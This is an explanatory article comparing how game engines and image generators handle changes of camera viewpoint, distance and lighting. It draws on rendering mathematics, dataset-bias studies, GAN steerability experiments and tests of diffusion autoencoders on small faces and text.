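# How image generators and video game engines handle changes of viewpoint, distance and lighting

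## How a game engine and an image generator each produce a picture

An image generator is a neural network that produces pictures, usually from a written description (the prompt), after training on a large collection of existing images. A video game engine holds a three-dimensional model of a place in memory and computes every picture from that model, often sixty times a second. A viewer may not be able to tell which method produced a single still, but the difference becomes visible when somebody moves the camera, walks towards a distant object or shifts the light. For example, when the light moves in a game, a door stays in place and its shadow shifts, while an image generator asked for the same change may produce a different door.

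Newer generators have overcome several of these early failures, and some now run interactively, as games do. The Stanford course *Visual Computing Systems* (2026) describes video models that predict the next frame from the frames so far and a user's action. These are one kind of world model, a model that predicts how a scene will look after an action or a camera move. The challenges it lists for building one include encoding the world's state so that the picture stays consistent over time. The course's students also debate whether to bet on world models or on a traditional simulation engine. An engine is easier to explain than a world model because people designed each of its steps.

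### From a stored scene to a frame

A game engine starts from a scene state, a stored description of what exists and where, which the program keeps independently of any one picture. Most objects in it are meshes, which are surfaces built from small triangles. Each corner of a triangle, called a vertex, has three coordinates. Each surface has a material, which covers its colour, its shininess and often a texture, an image wrapped around the surface. Separately from the scene state, the program keeps a list of lights and a set of camera parameters, the numbers that describe the camera's position, direction and lens. A part of the engine called the renderer turns all this into a picture.

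LearnOpenGL's *Coordinate Systems*, a chapter of an online course in graphics programming, follows a vertex through the process. An artist models a chair around the chair's own centre. A grid of numbers called the model matrix then moves, turns and resizes the chair so that it stands in its proper place in the room. The view matrix re-expresses that place relative to the camera. (Moving a camera back by three metres and moving the whole world forward by three metres are the same arithmetic, and the program does the latter.) The projection matrix applies the lens, and the hardware discards whatever lies outside the camera's field of view. A division by distance makes far things small, and a final step maps the result to pixels. In one line, reading from right to left:

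clip position = projection × view × model × local position

When a player looks around, only the view matrix changes. The coordinates the artist gave the chair stay the same, and so does the model matrix that places the chair in the room.

The renderer now has triangles on a flat screen and must colour them in. In Microsoft's *Graphics pipeline*, the documentation for the Direct3D graphics interface, a rasterizer first finds which pixels each triangle covers. A small program called a pixel shader then computes a colour for each of those pixels, and an output stage merges the colours into the final image. To handle overlaps, the engine stores each pixel's distance to the nearest surface drawn so far in a depth buffer, or z-buffer. If a new surface is nearer, its colour replaces the old one; if it is farther away, the engine discards it. LearnOpenGL shows a spinning cube without this depth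 test, and some of its far sides appear painted over the near ones because triangles arrive in no guaranteed order. With the test switched on, near surfaces hide far ones correctly from every camera position, without the programmer having to specify which surfaces hide which.

Shading depends on the material, the direction the surface faces, and the direction of the light. Shadows take more work because the renderer must also check whether another object blocks the light. Most games use the technique explained in LearnOpenGL's *Shadow Mapping*, which draws the scene twice. In the first pass, the renderer places a camera at the light and saves only depths, which record how far the light travels in each direction before it hits something. In the second pass, it draws the scene from the player's camera and compares each visible point's distance from the light with the saved depth. In LearnOpenGL's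 example, a point is at depth 0.9 and the saved depth is 0.4, so the point is in shadow because something closer to the light blocks it.

### One scene in numbers

*Pinhole Image Formation and linear perspective*, a chapter of an online textbook from MIT, derives the rule for perspective from two similar triangles, one in the world and one inside the camera. A point appears in the image at x' = fX/Z, where X is its sideways position in the world, Z its depth in front of the camera and f the focal length. Heights follow the same rule, so an object of height H has an image of height fH/Z.

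If f is 1,000 pixels, a screen 1,920 pixels wide has a horizontal field of view of about 88 degrees. A person 1.8 metres tall who stands 3 metres away is then 1,000 × 1.8 / 3 = 600 pixels tall on the screen. At 12 metres, four times as far away, the same person is 150 pixels tall, a quarter of the previous height.

If the camera moves half a metre to the right without turning, every point in the picture moves left by f × 0.5 / Z. A point 2 metres away moves by 250 pixels, and a point 50 metres away by only 10. This unequal movement is called parallax, and it carries information about depth. The person at 12 metres has to move by about 42 pixels. If a generator returns a second picture in which that person is still 150 pixels tall but has moved by 125, each picture could look perfect alone, but the pair does not fit any static scene. The person's height implies a distance of 12 metres, while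 the movement implies 4.

Turning the camera on the spot produces no parallax. According to the textbook, a flat warp of the image relates the views before and after the turn, so people can stitch panoramas together without knowing how far away anything is.

Zooming is also different from walking forward. Suppose a 10-metre tree stands 50 metres from the camera, behind the person at 12 metres, and appears 200 pixels tall. Doubling the focal length doubles the height of both in the picture, the person to 300 pixels and the tree to 400. Walking 6 metres forward also brings the person to 300 pixels, but the tree, now 44 metres away, grows only to about 227. A zoom can be imitated by cropping and enlarging a photograph, though at lower resolution. Imitating the walk requires knowing the depths in the scene and what was hidden behind the person.

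The length of a shadow depends on the sun's angle above the horizon. On level ground, a vertical pole 2 metres tall casts a shadow whose length is 2 metres divided by the tangent of that angle, which is 2 metres at 45 degrees and about 3.5 metres at 30 degrees. Because the sun's rays are practically parallel, the shadows of all other upright objects on that ground lengthen by the same factor of about 1.7 and point in the same direction. Changing the sun's angle therefore alters pixels all over the picture, by amounts that depend on each object's shape and position.

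### Why the frames agree, and what engines approximate

We can write a frame as R(S, C, L), where R is the renderer, S is the scene state, C is the camera parameters and L is the lights. A frame from another viewpoint is R(S, C′, L). The two frames are consistent because the renderer computes both from the same S, without comparing one with the other. If the player turns away from a chair, no pixel shows it, but its coordinates stay in memory. When the player turns back, the same calculation produces the same chair.

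This holds only while the program keeps S, and the engine's designers choose what it stores. Some open-world games save memory by deleting cars and pedestrians that are far enough out of view and creating new ones later, so a player who turns round may well find a different car.

Nor is the picture itself exact. Three of the usual approximations have to do with distance and light:

- **Level of detail.** With the lens above, a person 100 metres away is 18 pixels tall, and a mesh of 50,000 triangles would put many triangles into each pixel. Developers prepare simpler versions of the mesh, and the engine switches between them by distance. Players sometimes notice the switch as a sudden "pop" in an object's outline.
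- **Texture filtering.** Take a brick texture 1,024 pixels wide on a distant wall that covers 64 pixels of the screen. Each screen pixel now spans 16 texture pixels in each direction. If the renderer picked just one of them, the bricks would shimmer with every small camera movement. So engines store copies of the texture at half size, quarter size and so on (mipmaps), and read from a copy that roughly matches the size on screen. The shimmer goes, and some fine detail goes with it.
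- **Baked light.** Light that bounces from wall to wall is expensive to compute, so developers often compute it once, before the game ships, and store the result as a texture. It looks right until somebody moves the lamp. The stored brightness then stays on the wall unless the engine has another way of updating it.

Real-time shadows also have flaws, and according to LearnOpenGL, nobody has yet found a perfect method for producing them. Its example stores depths measured from the light in a grid of 1,024 by 1,024 samples. Where several visible points share one sample, some are lit and their neighbours are dark, which leaves stripes on the floor. The standard remedy is to shift the compared depths by a small amount, but too large a shift separates the shadows from the bases of the objects that cast them.

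Game engines often get light wrong, so a game frame should not be treated as a physically correct picture for judging a generator's mistakes. But a coarse shadow or a simplified mesh does not change the stored scene. If the engine draws a distant figure with a simpler mesh that leaves out her fingers, the same fingers reappear when the player walks up to her.

### What an image generator learns

An image generator is trained on pictures, typically with captions, to sample from a probability distribution p(x | y), where x is an image and y is a prompt. It should produce images about as often as they would appear among real pictures that fit the prompt. An enormous number of kitchens fit "a red chair in a kitchen", and each run starts from new random numbers and produces a picture of one of them.

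Two runs with the same prompt are independent draws:

p(x₁, x₂ | y) = p(x₁ | y) × p(x₂ | y)

Nothing in this formula represents a particular kitchen. Even a generator that had learned the distribution exactly would produce two different kitchens, and both would be correct by the standard of its training. Adding "the same kitchen, from the left" to the second prompt does not help if the system has kept no information about the first kitchen. Adding a precise camera setting c changes the target to p(x | y, c), but this specifies only the camera's position, not which kitchen it is in. To get pictures of the same kitchen, developers have to change the problem. They can train the model on several pictures of one scene at once so that it learns which pictures belong together, give it the first picture when asking for the second, or have the system build a scene and render it. All three approaches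 exist, and they fail in different ways.

An older family of image generators, the generative adversarial network (GAN), dates from 2014. It consists of two networks. The generator turns a vector of random numbers, called the latent, into an image. The discriminator learns to tell generated images from real photographs, while the generator learns to produce images that the discriminator misclassifies. Only the generator is needed after training. A given latent always yields the same image, and nearby latents usually yield similar images, so small steps through the space of latents usually change the picture gradually. Steps in some directions closely resemble camera movements. In *On the "Steerability" of Generative Adversarial Networks*, Jahanian, Chai and Isola (2019) compare GANs with the traditional graphics used in game engines, which can render a realistic scene but cannot invent its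 detailed content. A GAN can invent that content, but users cannot yet move around in it as they can in a game. The researchers found directions that resemble walking towards a dog, but only up to a limit.

Most image generators since the early 2020s have been diffusion models. In training, a program takes a picture and mixes noise into it:

noisy image = √a × image + √(1 − a) × noise

Here a runs from nearly 1 (almost all picture) to nearly 0 (almost all noise). The network receives the noisy image, the noise level and the prompt, and learns to predict the noise. Subtracting the prediction and rescaling gives an estimate of the clean picture. To generate a new picture, the program starts from pure noise and repeats the prediction over many steps, removing a little noise each time. Many diffusion models work on a different kind of latent, a compressed grid of numbers that a separate network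 decodes into pixels at the end. The grid saves computation but leaves few numbers for a small object.

*Structural Energy Guidance for View-Consistent Text-to-3D Generation* (Zhang, Tong and colleagues, 2026) sets out the mathematics of these steps. The network learns to approximate the gradient of the log-probability of noisy training images, so each step tends to move the picture towards regions where training images are concentrated. If most training pictures of dogs show the dog's face, a half-formed patch of noise that could still become either end of a dog is more likely to become a face. The derivation shows how an imbalance in the data can get into the pictures, but Zhang and colleagues do not take it as proof that any given model has such a bias, and it does not determine how large the imbalance is.

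### Which views people photograph

Psychologists noticed decades ago that people prefer some views of an object to others. When Stephen Palmer, Eleanor Rosch and Paul Chase asked people to rate pictures of a horse, people rated a slightly turned side view highest and a view from above lowest. The preferred angle is called the canonical view. The term also covers the angle and framing that people usually choose for a photograph, and one can test whether the preferred view and the usual photographic view coincide.

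Mezuman and Weiss (2012), in *Learning about Canonical Views from Internet Image Collections*, used Google's image search to test whether the most common views of objects online match the views people preferred in psychologists' experiments. They downloaded pictures of the twelve kinds of object used in the experiments, 400 each for four of them and 100 each for the rest, and grouped similar views by hand. For eleven of the twelve, the most common view online was the one people in the experiments had liked best, or its mirror image. For the horse, it was their second favourite.

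They then automated most of the search and extended it to hundreds of categories, including 552 kinds of mammal. In more than 60 per cent of the categories, the preferred view was from the side or the front. In 20 per cent it was an oblique view, which reveals the most about an object's shape, since a strict side view can hide two of an animal's four legs. People mostly see dogs from above, but many of the preferred photographs show them from a dog's own height. So a photo collection is not a fair sample of what people see, because it contains only what they thought worth photographing and putting on a web page.

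Photographs still show objects from views other than the most common one, and Mezuman and Weiss found that a category often has several common views. Collections also differ from one another. In *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias* (2011), Torralba and Efros trained a simple classifier to guess which of twelve research datasets a picture came from, and it was right 39 per cent of the time, against 8 per cent by chance. Part of that reflects subject matter, since some collections hold more city streets and others more countryside. But when they used only cars cropped from five of the datasets, a classifier was still right 61 per cent of the time, against 20 per cent by chance. One collection mostly showed cars from the side, while another showed them at unusual angles. Torralba and Efros also point out that objects in photographs found by keyword are almost always in the middle of the frame, and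 that nearly all the mugs in a Google image search had their handles on the right. Flipping half of the pictures left to right would balance the handles, but it would also reverse any writing on the mugs and would not add missing views, such as the underside.

*A Deeper Look at Dataset Bias* (2015) groups lighting with choice of camera and point of view as capture bias. *SNAP* (2025), a test of how shooting conditions affect computer vision, found that common vision datasets are significantly biased in the conditions under which their images were shot.

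These studies looked at collections that researchers use to train and test recognition systems. There is less evidence about the images that generators train on. Zhang and colleagues drew 10,000 random images from LAION-2B, the web collection behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, and used an automatic classifier to label each as a front, side or back view, leaving out doubtful cases. They found that front views dominated, but they call the study preliminary. Many pictures have no front or back, and the classifier relies on CLIP, a network that learned to match images with text from the web, so it may be better at recognising fronts than backs. Still, the result agrees with the older work, and web photographs are unlikely to have become evenly spread across viewpoints since then.

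View coverage is how fully a training set samples the distances, angles and lighting under which an object can be seen. Researchers usually describe the angle with two numbers, the azimuth (how far round the object the camera stands) and the elevation (how far above or below the object's level it is). Coverage in a set of photographs depends on which views photographers happened to take, but an experimenter using computer graphics can choose it. *How useful is photo-realistic rendering for visual learning?* (2016) makes this point about rendered training images, whose viewpoints an experimenter can spread out evenly, though such images bring biases of their own.

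### Four candidate causes

When a generator fails at an unusual view, any of the four problems described so far could be the cause, not only the photographs it was trained on, and these problems need different fixes.

An image generator may fail with a particular angle, distance or lighting because its training set has too few pictures like that. If so, it should fail most often on views that are rare in the training set, and adding pictures of those views should make it fail less often.

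An image generator may have no way to receive camera parameters as numbers. A phrase such as "from the left" doesn't specify how far to the left, at what height, or whether it means the viewer's left or the subject's. Recent systems still face this problem. *An Evaluation Framework for Generating Multi-View Images of a Person* (2026) tests four image editors, including GPT Image 2 and Nano Banana Pro, by asking in words for a side view of a person, and it uses three wordings because the result might depend on the phrasing. If missing camera input causes a model's viewpoint errors, the model should do better once it gets the numbers, even with the same training pictures, though perhaps not in every case. *Camera Control for Text-to-Image Generation via Learning Viewpoint Tokens* (2026) adds such an input to existing generators and still reports a strong bias towards eye-level, centred views,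 especially for famous landmarks such as the Taj Mahal. The remaining bias seems to come from poor coverage of other views in the training pictures.

The system may store no scene state that two pictures could share. If so, pictures that are each plausible will contradict each other, and this should happen at ordinary angles as much as at rare ones. Training on more photographs of kitchens will not fix the problem, because the model would only get better at producing different kitchens.

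The system may have lost information it once had, either because its memory holds only a limited number of past frames or because its resolution gives a distant object too few pixels or latent numbers. These failures should get worse the longer an object is out of view or the farther away it is. A longer memory or a finer grid should help, without any change to the training pictures.

The causes can also act together, as when a user asks for a picture of the back of a woman's head. Photographs of the backs of heads are scarcer than photographs of faces, the words "back view" specify the angle only loosely, and two attempts may give her different hairstyles. If she is standing across the street, there may be too few pixels to show a hairstyle at all. Some of the most common fixes also address several causes at once. For example, a developer may train a generator on pictures of rendered objects,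 with each object drawn from many angles and each picture labelled with its camera position. This adds examples of scarce viewpoints, lets the model take a camera position as input, and gives it several pictures of the same object to learn from. Results often improve, but we can't tell from the improvement alone which of the three changes was responsible.

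## Zooming, shifting and rotating the images of a GAN

A GAN has no input for camera parameters, so any change of view has to come from changing its latent. In 2019, Jahanian and colleagues looked for steps through the latent space that imitate a zoom, a shift or a rotation, and measured how far these steps could go before the picture stopped changing or became unrealistic. This was one of the first careful measurements of these limits in a generator trained on a large collection of photographs. They loosely linked the limits to how much the photographs vary.

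Most of the experiments used BigGAN, which takes a latent and a category such as "robin" or "laptop". Its training pictures came from ImageNet, a research collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, and their framing is fairly uniform. *Corner Cases* (Fatima, Jung and Keuper, 2025) used the boxes that annotators had drawn around ImageNet's objects to compute each object's position and the share of the picture it fills. In most categories the objects are close to the centre, and on average they fill about half the picture. They rarely appear in the corners.

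### Finding a direction that zooms

The researchers wanted a vector w that would zoom the picture when they added it to any latent z. They had no labelled examples of zooming, but a program can imitate a zoom by cropping the middle of a picture and enlarging the crop. So they generated a picture G(z), edited it this way, and adjusted w until the picture from the shifted latent matched the edited one as closely as possible:

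w* = the w that minimises the average of ‖G(z + αw) − edit(G(z), α)‖²

The number α sets the size of the edit. For zoom, it is the logarithm of the scale factor, so doubling and halving are equal steps in opposite directions. BigGAN's weights stay fixed. The training used 20,000 latents and produced a single w for all the categories. It covered zooms of up to four times in or out, shifts of up to half the picture's width or height, and rotations of up to 45 degrees.

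Zooming out or shifting a picture leaves an empty border in the edited version. The researchers left this border out of the comparison, so BigGAN could fill it with anything. When they shifted a daisy down, sky appeared above it, and when they shifted it up, grass appeared below. The brightness direction turned day into night.

They also tried a non-linear walk. Instead of adding a fixed vector to the latent, they applied a small neural network several times in a row, each time changing the latent slightly. The direction of each step can therefore depend on the image.

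Spingarn Eliezer, Banner and Michaeli (2020), in *GAN "Steerability" without optimization*, found similar directions without any training. BigGAN's first layer turns the latent into a coarse 4 by 4 grid, which largely fixes the layout of the picture. They used that layer's weights to calculate which change to the latent would best shift or enlarge the grid. This took about a ten-thousandth of the time that optimisation takes and changed the sizes and positions of objects by similar amounts, so the directions seem to be a property of BigGAN itself rather than a result of how researchers trained them.

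### Where the movement stops

When Jahanian and colleagues zoomed in on a Persian cat, it stopped growing before it reached the size they had asked for. When they zoomed out, it looked less and less real and eventually stopped shrinking. A daisy moved up and down but never out of the frame. A pizza did not rotate at all, however large they made the step size α.

To put numbers on this, they ran an object detector, a network that draws a box around each object it recognises. The share of the picture inside the box measures zoom, and the centre of the box measures shift. A detector may still find a cat in an ugly picture, though, so they also needed a measure of image quality. They used the Fréchet Inception Distance, or FID, from *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule* (2017). To compute it, a program passes a set of real photographs and a set of generated pictures through Inception-V3,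 a classifier trained on ImageNet. For each picture it keeps the 2,048 numbers from the classifier's next-to-last layer. It then calculates the mean μ and the covariance Σ of those numbers in each set:

FID = ‖μ_real − μ_gen‖² + trace(Σ_real + Σ_gen − 2(Σ_real Σ_gen)^½)

A low FID means that the two sets are similar in these statistics. FID therefore measures how far the generated images are from typical photographs, and it measures quality only indirectly. A set of flawless close-ups could score badly if photographers seldom take such close-ups.

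In BigGAN's ordinary output, the centre of the object is most often in the middle of the frame. The shift directions moved this most common position to anywhere between 0.3 and 0.7 of the picture's width or height. FID rose sharply when the requested vertical shift exceeded 150 pixels. Each further zoom step changed the object's size less than the one before, and FID also rose past a factor of about eight, in or out. These figures depend on how w was trained as well as on the training photographs, since w was trained only on zooms of up to four times.

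Some directions also changed things the researchers had not meant to change. In Progressive GAN, an older generator, zooming altered the lighting. Spingarn Eliezer and colleagues describe a similar coupling that comes from the data. In many datasets, small objects can be anywhere in the frame but large ones are nearly always in the middle, so a step that enlarges an object may also move it to the centre. In a game engine, changing the lens does not move the camera or change the lights.

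### Robins and laptops

The same step changed some categories much more than others. A direction that added red recoloured a jellyfish but left a goldfinch yellow, and a direction that turned red sports cars blue had no effect on fire engines. Sports cars come in many colours, while nearly all fire engines are red, which suggested that the GAN can change a category only as much as that category's training photographs vary.

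To test this, Jahanian and colleagues took a random 100 categories. For each one they measured the spread of the training photographs, as the standard deviation σ of the object's size, its position or the picture's brightness. They then generated 200 pictures with a large step in one direction and 200 with an equally large step in the other, and took the difference between the two averages:

Δμ = μ(+α*) − μ(−α*)

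The step α* was the same for every category, and small enough to keep FID below 22. Robins appear at much the same size in most of their photographs, and the zoom direction barely changed their size. Laptops appear at many sizes, and the same direction changed theirs a great deal. Across all the categories, σ and Δμ had these correlations:

| | Brightness | Horizontal shift | Vertical shift | Zoom |
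|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear walk | 0.59 | 0.28 | 0.39 | 0.37 |
| Non-linear walk | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.60 |

All eight correlations are positive, and the paper gives p < 0.001 for each. By the usual formula, a correlation of 0.28 over 100 categories has a p-value nearer 0.005, but even that correlation is unlikely to be due to chance. So categories with more varied photographs tend to allow larger changes.

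The tendency is weak, however. The square of a correlation is the share of the variation that a straight-line relationship accounts for, which is 14 per cent for zoom with the linear walk and 8 per cent for horizontal shift. Even the highest correlation in the table, 0.60, leaves almost two thirds of the variation between categories unexplained.

Part of the remainder comes from the search method. The two rows of the table used the same photographs and generator and differed only in the walk, yet the correlation for zoom rose from 0.37 to 0.60 with the non-linear walk. That walk also produced less realistic pictures, so the higher correlation does not make it the better method. Spingarn Eliezer and colleagues found that it also tended to change the brightness, and that long walks within a category all ended at the same distorted image.

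Another part may come from the generator. The standard deviation σ describes the variety in the photographs, and BigGAN may not have learned all of it. Huh, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Transforming and Projecting Images into Class-conditional Generative Networks*, ran an object detector over 10,000 real and generated images. ImageNet's objects cluster in the middle of the frame, but a fair number lie elsewhere. BigGAN's objects cluster more tightly, and most of the unusual positions and sizes are missing. GANs are prone to this fault, called mode collapse, in which the generator produces only part of the range it saw in training. It does not affect every category in every GAN. For example, according to *RA-ClipScore* (2026), the later generator StyleGAN-XL shows rotary telephones in more varied positions than the real photographs do.

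A correlation across categories also can't establish that varied photographs cause larger changes, because robins and laptops differ in many ways besides their framing. A laptop, for instance, has a simple rigid shape that may be easier to draw at any size. A better test would change only the training pictures.

### Changing the training pictures

Zhao, Ren and colleagues had already run an experiment of this kind on simple drawings of a two-coloured disc in *Bias and Generalization in Deep Generative Models* (2018). In one training set, the discs varied in position and colours but were all the same size. In another, they were all in the same position. A GAN trained on either set drew discs close to the fixed size or position, although when the size was fixed, it drew them slightly too large more often than slightly too small.

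Jahanian and colleagues did the opposite and added variety to the training data. They trained three versions of a small GAN on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They trained the first on the original digits, and the second on those digits plus copies that a program had zoomed, shifted or rotated, a technique called data augmentation. For the third, they used the augmented digits and trained the generator and the direction w together, so that the generator could learn a latent space in which the edit is a straight line.

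The first version made the largest errors in matching the edited pictures. Its digits became patchy under large steps, and some turned into other digits. Augmentation reduced the error, and joint training reduced it further. The first two versions differ only in their training pictures, so comparing them gives much stronger evidence than the correlations do that missing views limit what a GAN can do.

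None of the three versions of the remedy produced realistic changes on CIFAR10, a collection of small colour photographs, and joint training did worst. The researchers don't identify the reason. Photographs are harder to generate than digits, and they may also be harder to augment. A digit on a plain black background still looks natural after it is shifted, but shifting a photograph cuts off a strip on one side and leaves a gap on the other.

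Other GAN developers have tried to prevent the effect that helped with MNIST. When photographs are scarce, they train on altered copies, but they do not want the alterations to appear in the generated pictures. *Training Generative Adversarial Networks with Limited Data* (2020) calls the appearance of these alterations leaking. In one of its tests, an existing method that shifted the pictures during training produced a GAN whose faces were shifted too, and the average of 10,000 of them was visibly blurred. The paper's own method avoids this. A later survey, *Generative Adversarial Networks with Limited Data* (2025), explains that the discriminator sees only altered pictures, both real and generated, so the generator has no reason to add the alterations itself. Leaking is the intended result, however, when augmentation is used to make the generator cover more framings.

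Training on crops can also teach a model unwanted associations. *Asuka-FM* (2026) describes text-to-image models that learn from off-centre crops, each labelled with its position in the full picture, so that a user can move a "virtual camera" by asking for other positions. This worked well with a collection of wide and tall illustrations. With square, centred pictures made by other generators, some scenes warped or lost their background when the virtual camera moved. According to the paper, an off-centre crop of a centred picture usually cuts through the subject, so the model learned to associate off-centre positions with truncated subjects. The two collections differed in style as well as framing, so the comparison is suggestive at best.

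### A crop is not a step forward

These are all edits to a flat picture, and most camera moves change an image in ways that such edits do not. In the earlier example of a person standing in front of a tree, zooming in and walking forward made the person equally tall, but the tree reached 400 pixels with the zoom and only about 227 with the walk. The edit used to train w is a crop, so the tree in its target image would be 400 pixels tall. If BigGAN had correctly shown the view after walking towards the person, the training would have counted the smaller tree as an error. The object detector would not have measured a difference, because the box around the person is the same in both cases.

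Some of the edits match things a real camera can do. Cropping is equivalent to using a longer lens, and sliding the whole picture sideways is close to turning the camera slightly on the spot. None of them is equivalent to moving the camera to a new place, so none produces parallax. The same is true of the "3D" rotation, which Jahanian and colleagues describe as treating the image as a rotating billboard. Turning a billboard of a dog by 45 degrees squeezes and slants the picture but doesn't bring the dog's flank into view, the way turning a real dog would.

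The method can't easily do better because it needs a program to make the edited picture, and no simple program can produce the far side of a dog from a photograph of the front. Augmentation has the same problem because it can only rearrange what a photograph already contains. *HoloGAN* (2019) adds that the networks are poorly suited to the task, since it is very difficult to rotate an object in three dimensions with filters that work on flat images.

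BigGAN still learned something about depth. Spingarn Eliezer and colleagues also searched for the directions that change the output of BigGAN's layers most, without specifying any edit in advance. Some of these directions resemble a change in the camera's 3D pose, but there was no target picture to compare them with, so the finding rests on how the results look. The correlations between data and range of movement apply only to framing and brightness. They don't cover rotation, even in the flat plane, because a detector's box doesn't record an angle, so the pizza example remains unexplained.

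### The same question for diffusion models

BigGAN is now an old system. For diffusion models, the closest equivalent of the steerability test is in *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?* (Sethi, Zeng and colleagues, 2026). The researchers trained small diffusion models from scratch on simple drawings, rather than searching for directions in a finished model. They gave each model the desired size, position or angle as a number, then asked for values outside the range it had seen. This removes two of the uncertainties in the BigGAN experiments, because the researchers knew exactly what the training pictures contained and each model had an input made for specifying the change.

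For size, the training circles had radii from 5 to 20 pixels on a canvas of 64 by 64. The models drew these almost perfectly, including in-between sizes that were missing from the training data. Above the range, all three training runs worked up to a radius of 24 pixels and failed from 27. In single runs with other ranges, the limits moved with the training data. A model trained on radii from 9 to 16 worked from 5 to 18, and one trained on 11 to 26 worked from 7 to at least 32. Increasing the number of training pictures from 10,000 to 80,000 without widening the range made no clear difference.

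Position was harder. When asked for a circle at least four pixels outside the region covered in training, the models put it within two pixels of the right place only 30 per cent of the time. At extreme positions, they placed it too close to the middle. In models that controlled both position and size, an unfamiliar position also reduced accuracy on familiar sizes from nearly 100 per cent to 9 per cent. Zoom and centring are linked in much the same way in GANs.

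The rotation results show that success depends on more than the coverage of the training data. The training pictures showed arrows at every angle except those within 45 degrees of pointing right. Ten training runs differed only in their random numbers. Four drew arrows correctly at all the missing angles, but three produced X-shaped blobs near the middle of the gap. If chance alone can make this much difference between runs, it is less surprising that data spread explained so little of the variation between BigGAN's categories.

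Simple drawings differ greatly from photographs, so Sethi and colleagues also tested eight existing text-to-image models, from Stable Diffusion 1.5 to FLUX.2 klein (2026). They prompted the models for a red circle of a certain width or in a certain part of the frame, or for an arrow pointing in one of eight directions. FLUX.2 klein got the position right 89 per cent of the time and the direction 74 per cent, while several older models did no better than chance on either. None of the eight beat chance on size. Asking for a circle 100 pixels wider made the circle in the picture only one to eight pixels wider on average.

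Nobody outside the developers knows how circles of different sizes are distributed in those models' training data, so we can't conclude that gaps in the data caused this failure. The wording of the request could also be a cause. When Sethi and colleagues gave one of their own small models each size as a sentence encoded by CLIP, instead of as a number, it still drew every size it had trained on, but its accuracy on the sizes in between was 13 per cent, compared with 97 per cent for the models that received numbers.

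## Why distant objects and changes of scale cause trouble

A game engine draws near and distant people from the same stored scene, though it may switch to a simpler mesh for the distant ones. An image generator has to invent each person at whatever size the picture requires, and the first Stable Diffusion models often smeared faces in the background. A small figure in the distance gets very little of a generator's capacity. Missing views in the training data can't fully explain the problem, because crowds and street scenes are common in photographs.

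### Sixty-four numbers for a face

The network that decodes a diffusion model's latent grid into pixels is half of an autoencoder. The other half, the encoder, compresses pictures into such grids for training. In the first Stable Diffusion models, each cell covers 8 by 8 pixels and holds four numbers, one per channel. Those 64 pixels have 192 colour values (red, green and blue for each), so the encoder stores one number for every 48 colour values. A face 32 pixels across goes from 3,072 colour values to 64 numbers. In the earlier example, the person 12 metres away was 150 pixels tall, with a head about 20 pixels high, so the head spans only about two and a half cells from top to bottom.

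We can't judge how bad the face will look from these counts alone. Neighbouring pixels are usually similar, so many of the 3,072 values are redundant. A decoder trained on many faces can also produce a plausible nose from very little information, although preserving one particular face is harder.

*TokBench* (Wu, Luo and colleagues, 2025) measured this loss by passing photographs containing 17,700 faces through various autoencoders and back, then using a face-recognition network to compare each face before and after. A score of 1 means the network detects no difference. The table covers faces whose longer side is 5 to 10 per cent of the picture's, at two picture sizes.

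| Autoencoder | 512-pixel picture (faces of 26 to 51 pixels) | 1,024-pixel picture (faces of 51 to 102 pixels) |
|---|---|---|
| SDXL, 4 channels | 0.31 | 0.69 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5, 16 channels | 0.61 | 0.94 |
| FLUX.1, 16 channels | 0.71 | 0.97 |
| Resizing only, no autoencoder | 0.95 | 1.00 |

The autoencoder in SDXL, the 2023 version of Stable Diffusion, loses most of what identifies a face in the smaller picture. Doubling the picture's width and height gives each face four times as many latent numbers and more than doubles the score. The newer autoencoders do better at both sizes, and in the larger picture the FLUX.1 autoencoder does almost as well as no compression. Big faces were much less of a problem, and even SDXL scored 0.87 on faces that take up more than a fifth of the length of a 512-pixel picture.

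The newer autoencoders differ from SDXL's in both training and number of channels, so the table can't separate the effects of the two. *Emu* (2023) changed only the number of channels and found that 16 preserved much more detail than the usual 4. *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (2024), which introduced Stable Diffusion 3, compared 4, 8 and 16 channels with the same 8-pixel cells. The peak signal-to-noise ratio, a measure of accuracy that rises by 10 decibels when the mean squared error falls to a tenth, rose from 25.1 to 26.4 to 28.6 decibels, so going from 4 to 16 channels cut the squared error by more than half. But more channels also give the generator more numbers to predict, which is harder and calls for a larger model.

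Developers also want bigger cells, because the cost of the attention layers in a modern generator grows with the square of the number of cells. Doubling a cell's width leaves a quarter as many cells and cuts that cost to a sixteenth. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Qwen-Image-VAE-2.0 Technical Report*, start from the principle that fidelity depends largely on the total count of latent numbers:

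N = C × H × W / f²

Here C is the number of channels, H and W are the picture's height and width in pixels, and f is the width of a cell. Bigger cells therefore need not lose detail if developers add channels. The image generator in *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* (2026) has 16-pixel cells with 64 channels, which gives the same N as 8-pixel cells with 16. FLUX.2 raised N by using 32 channels in its autoencoder, twice as many as FLUX.1's, according to *SeFi-Image* (2026). A 32-pixel face therefore gets 512 numbers instead of the original 64.

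*Qwen-Image-VAE-2.0* tested the principle on pages of small print, with English characters about 10 pixels wide and Chinese ones about 16. It ran text-recognition software on the pages before and after compression and measured how well the two readings agreed. Among autoencoders with 16-pixel cells, one with 16 channels scored 0.15, while FLUX.2's and the paper's own best, both with the equivalent of 128, scored 0.95 and 0.96. But another with 768 channels scored only 0.04. It was built on a network trained to recognise what pictures show, a task that depends little on the exact strokes of a letter. The number of channels therefore limits how much fine detail an encoder can keep, but how much it actually keeps also depends on its training.

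The loss also carries over into generated pictures. *i1* (2026) compared text-to-image models that used different autoencoders. With VA-VAE, which visibly distorts letters, the score for rendering long texts was 0.13, against 0.21 with FLUX.2's autoencoder and 0.27 with Qwen-Image's. Yet VA-VAE had the highest score of the three on DPG, a general benchmark for text-to-image models, so a generator can do well on a general test and still garble small details.

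### Small objects count for little in training

Even with a good autoencoder, a generator may leave out a distant object. Jeong, You and Kim (2026), in *TOGBench*, studied this with aerial photographs, in which cars, ships and people are mostly 8 to 22 pixels across. They fitted FLUX.1 with an adapter that takes a map of boxes labelled by kind of object, and generated 500 scenes with the layouts of real photographs. Averaged over seven kinds of object, three object detectors found the labelled objects about 36 per cent less often in the generated pictures than in the real ones. When the detectors did find an object in a generated picture, they were also a third less likely to identify it correctly.

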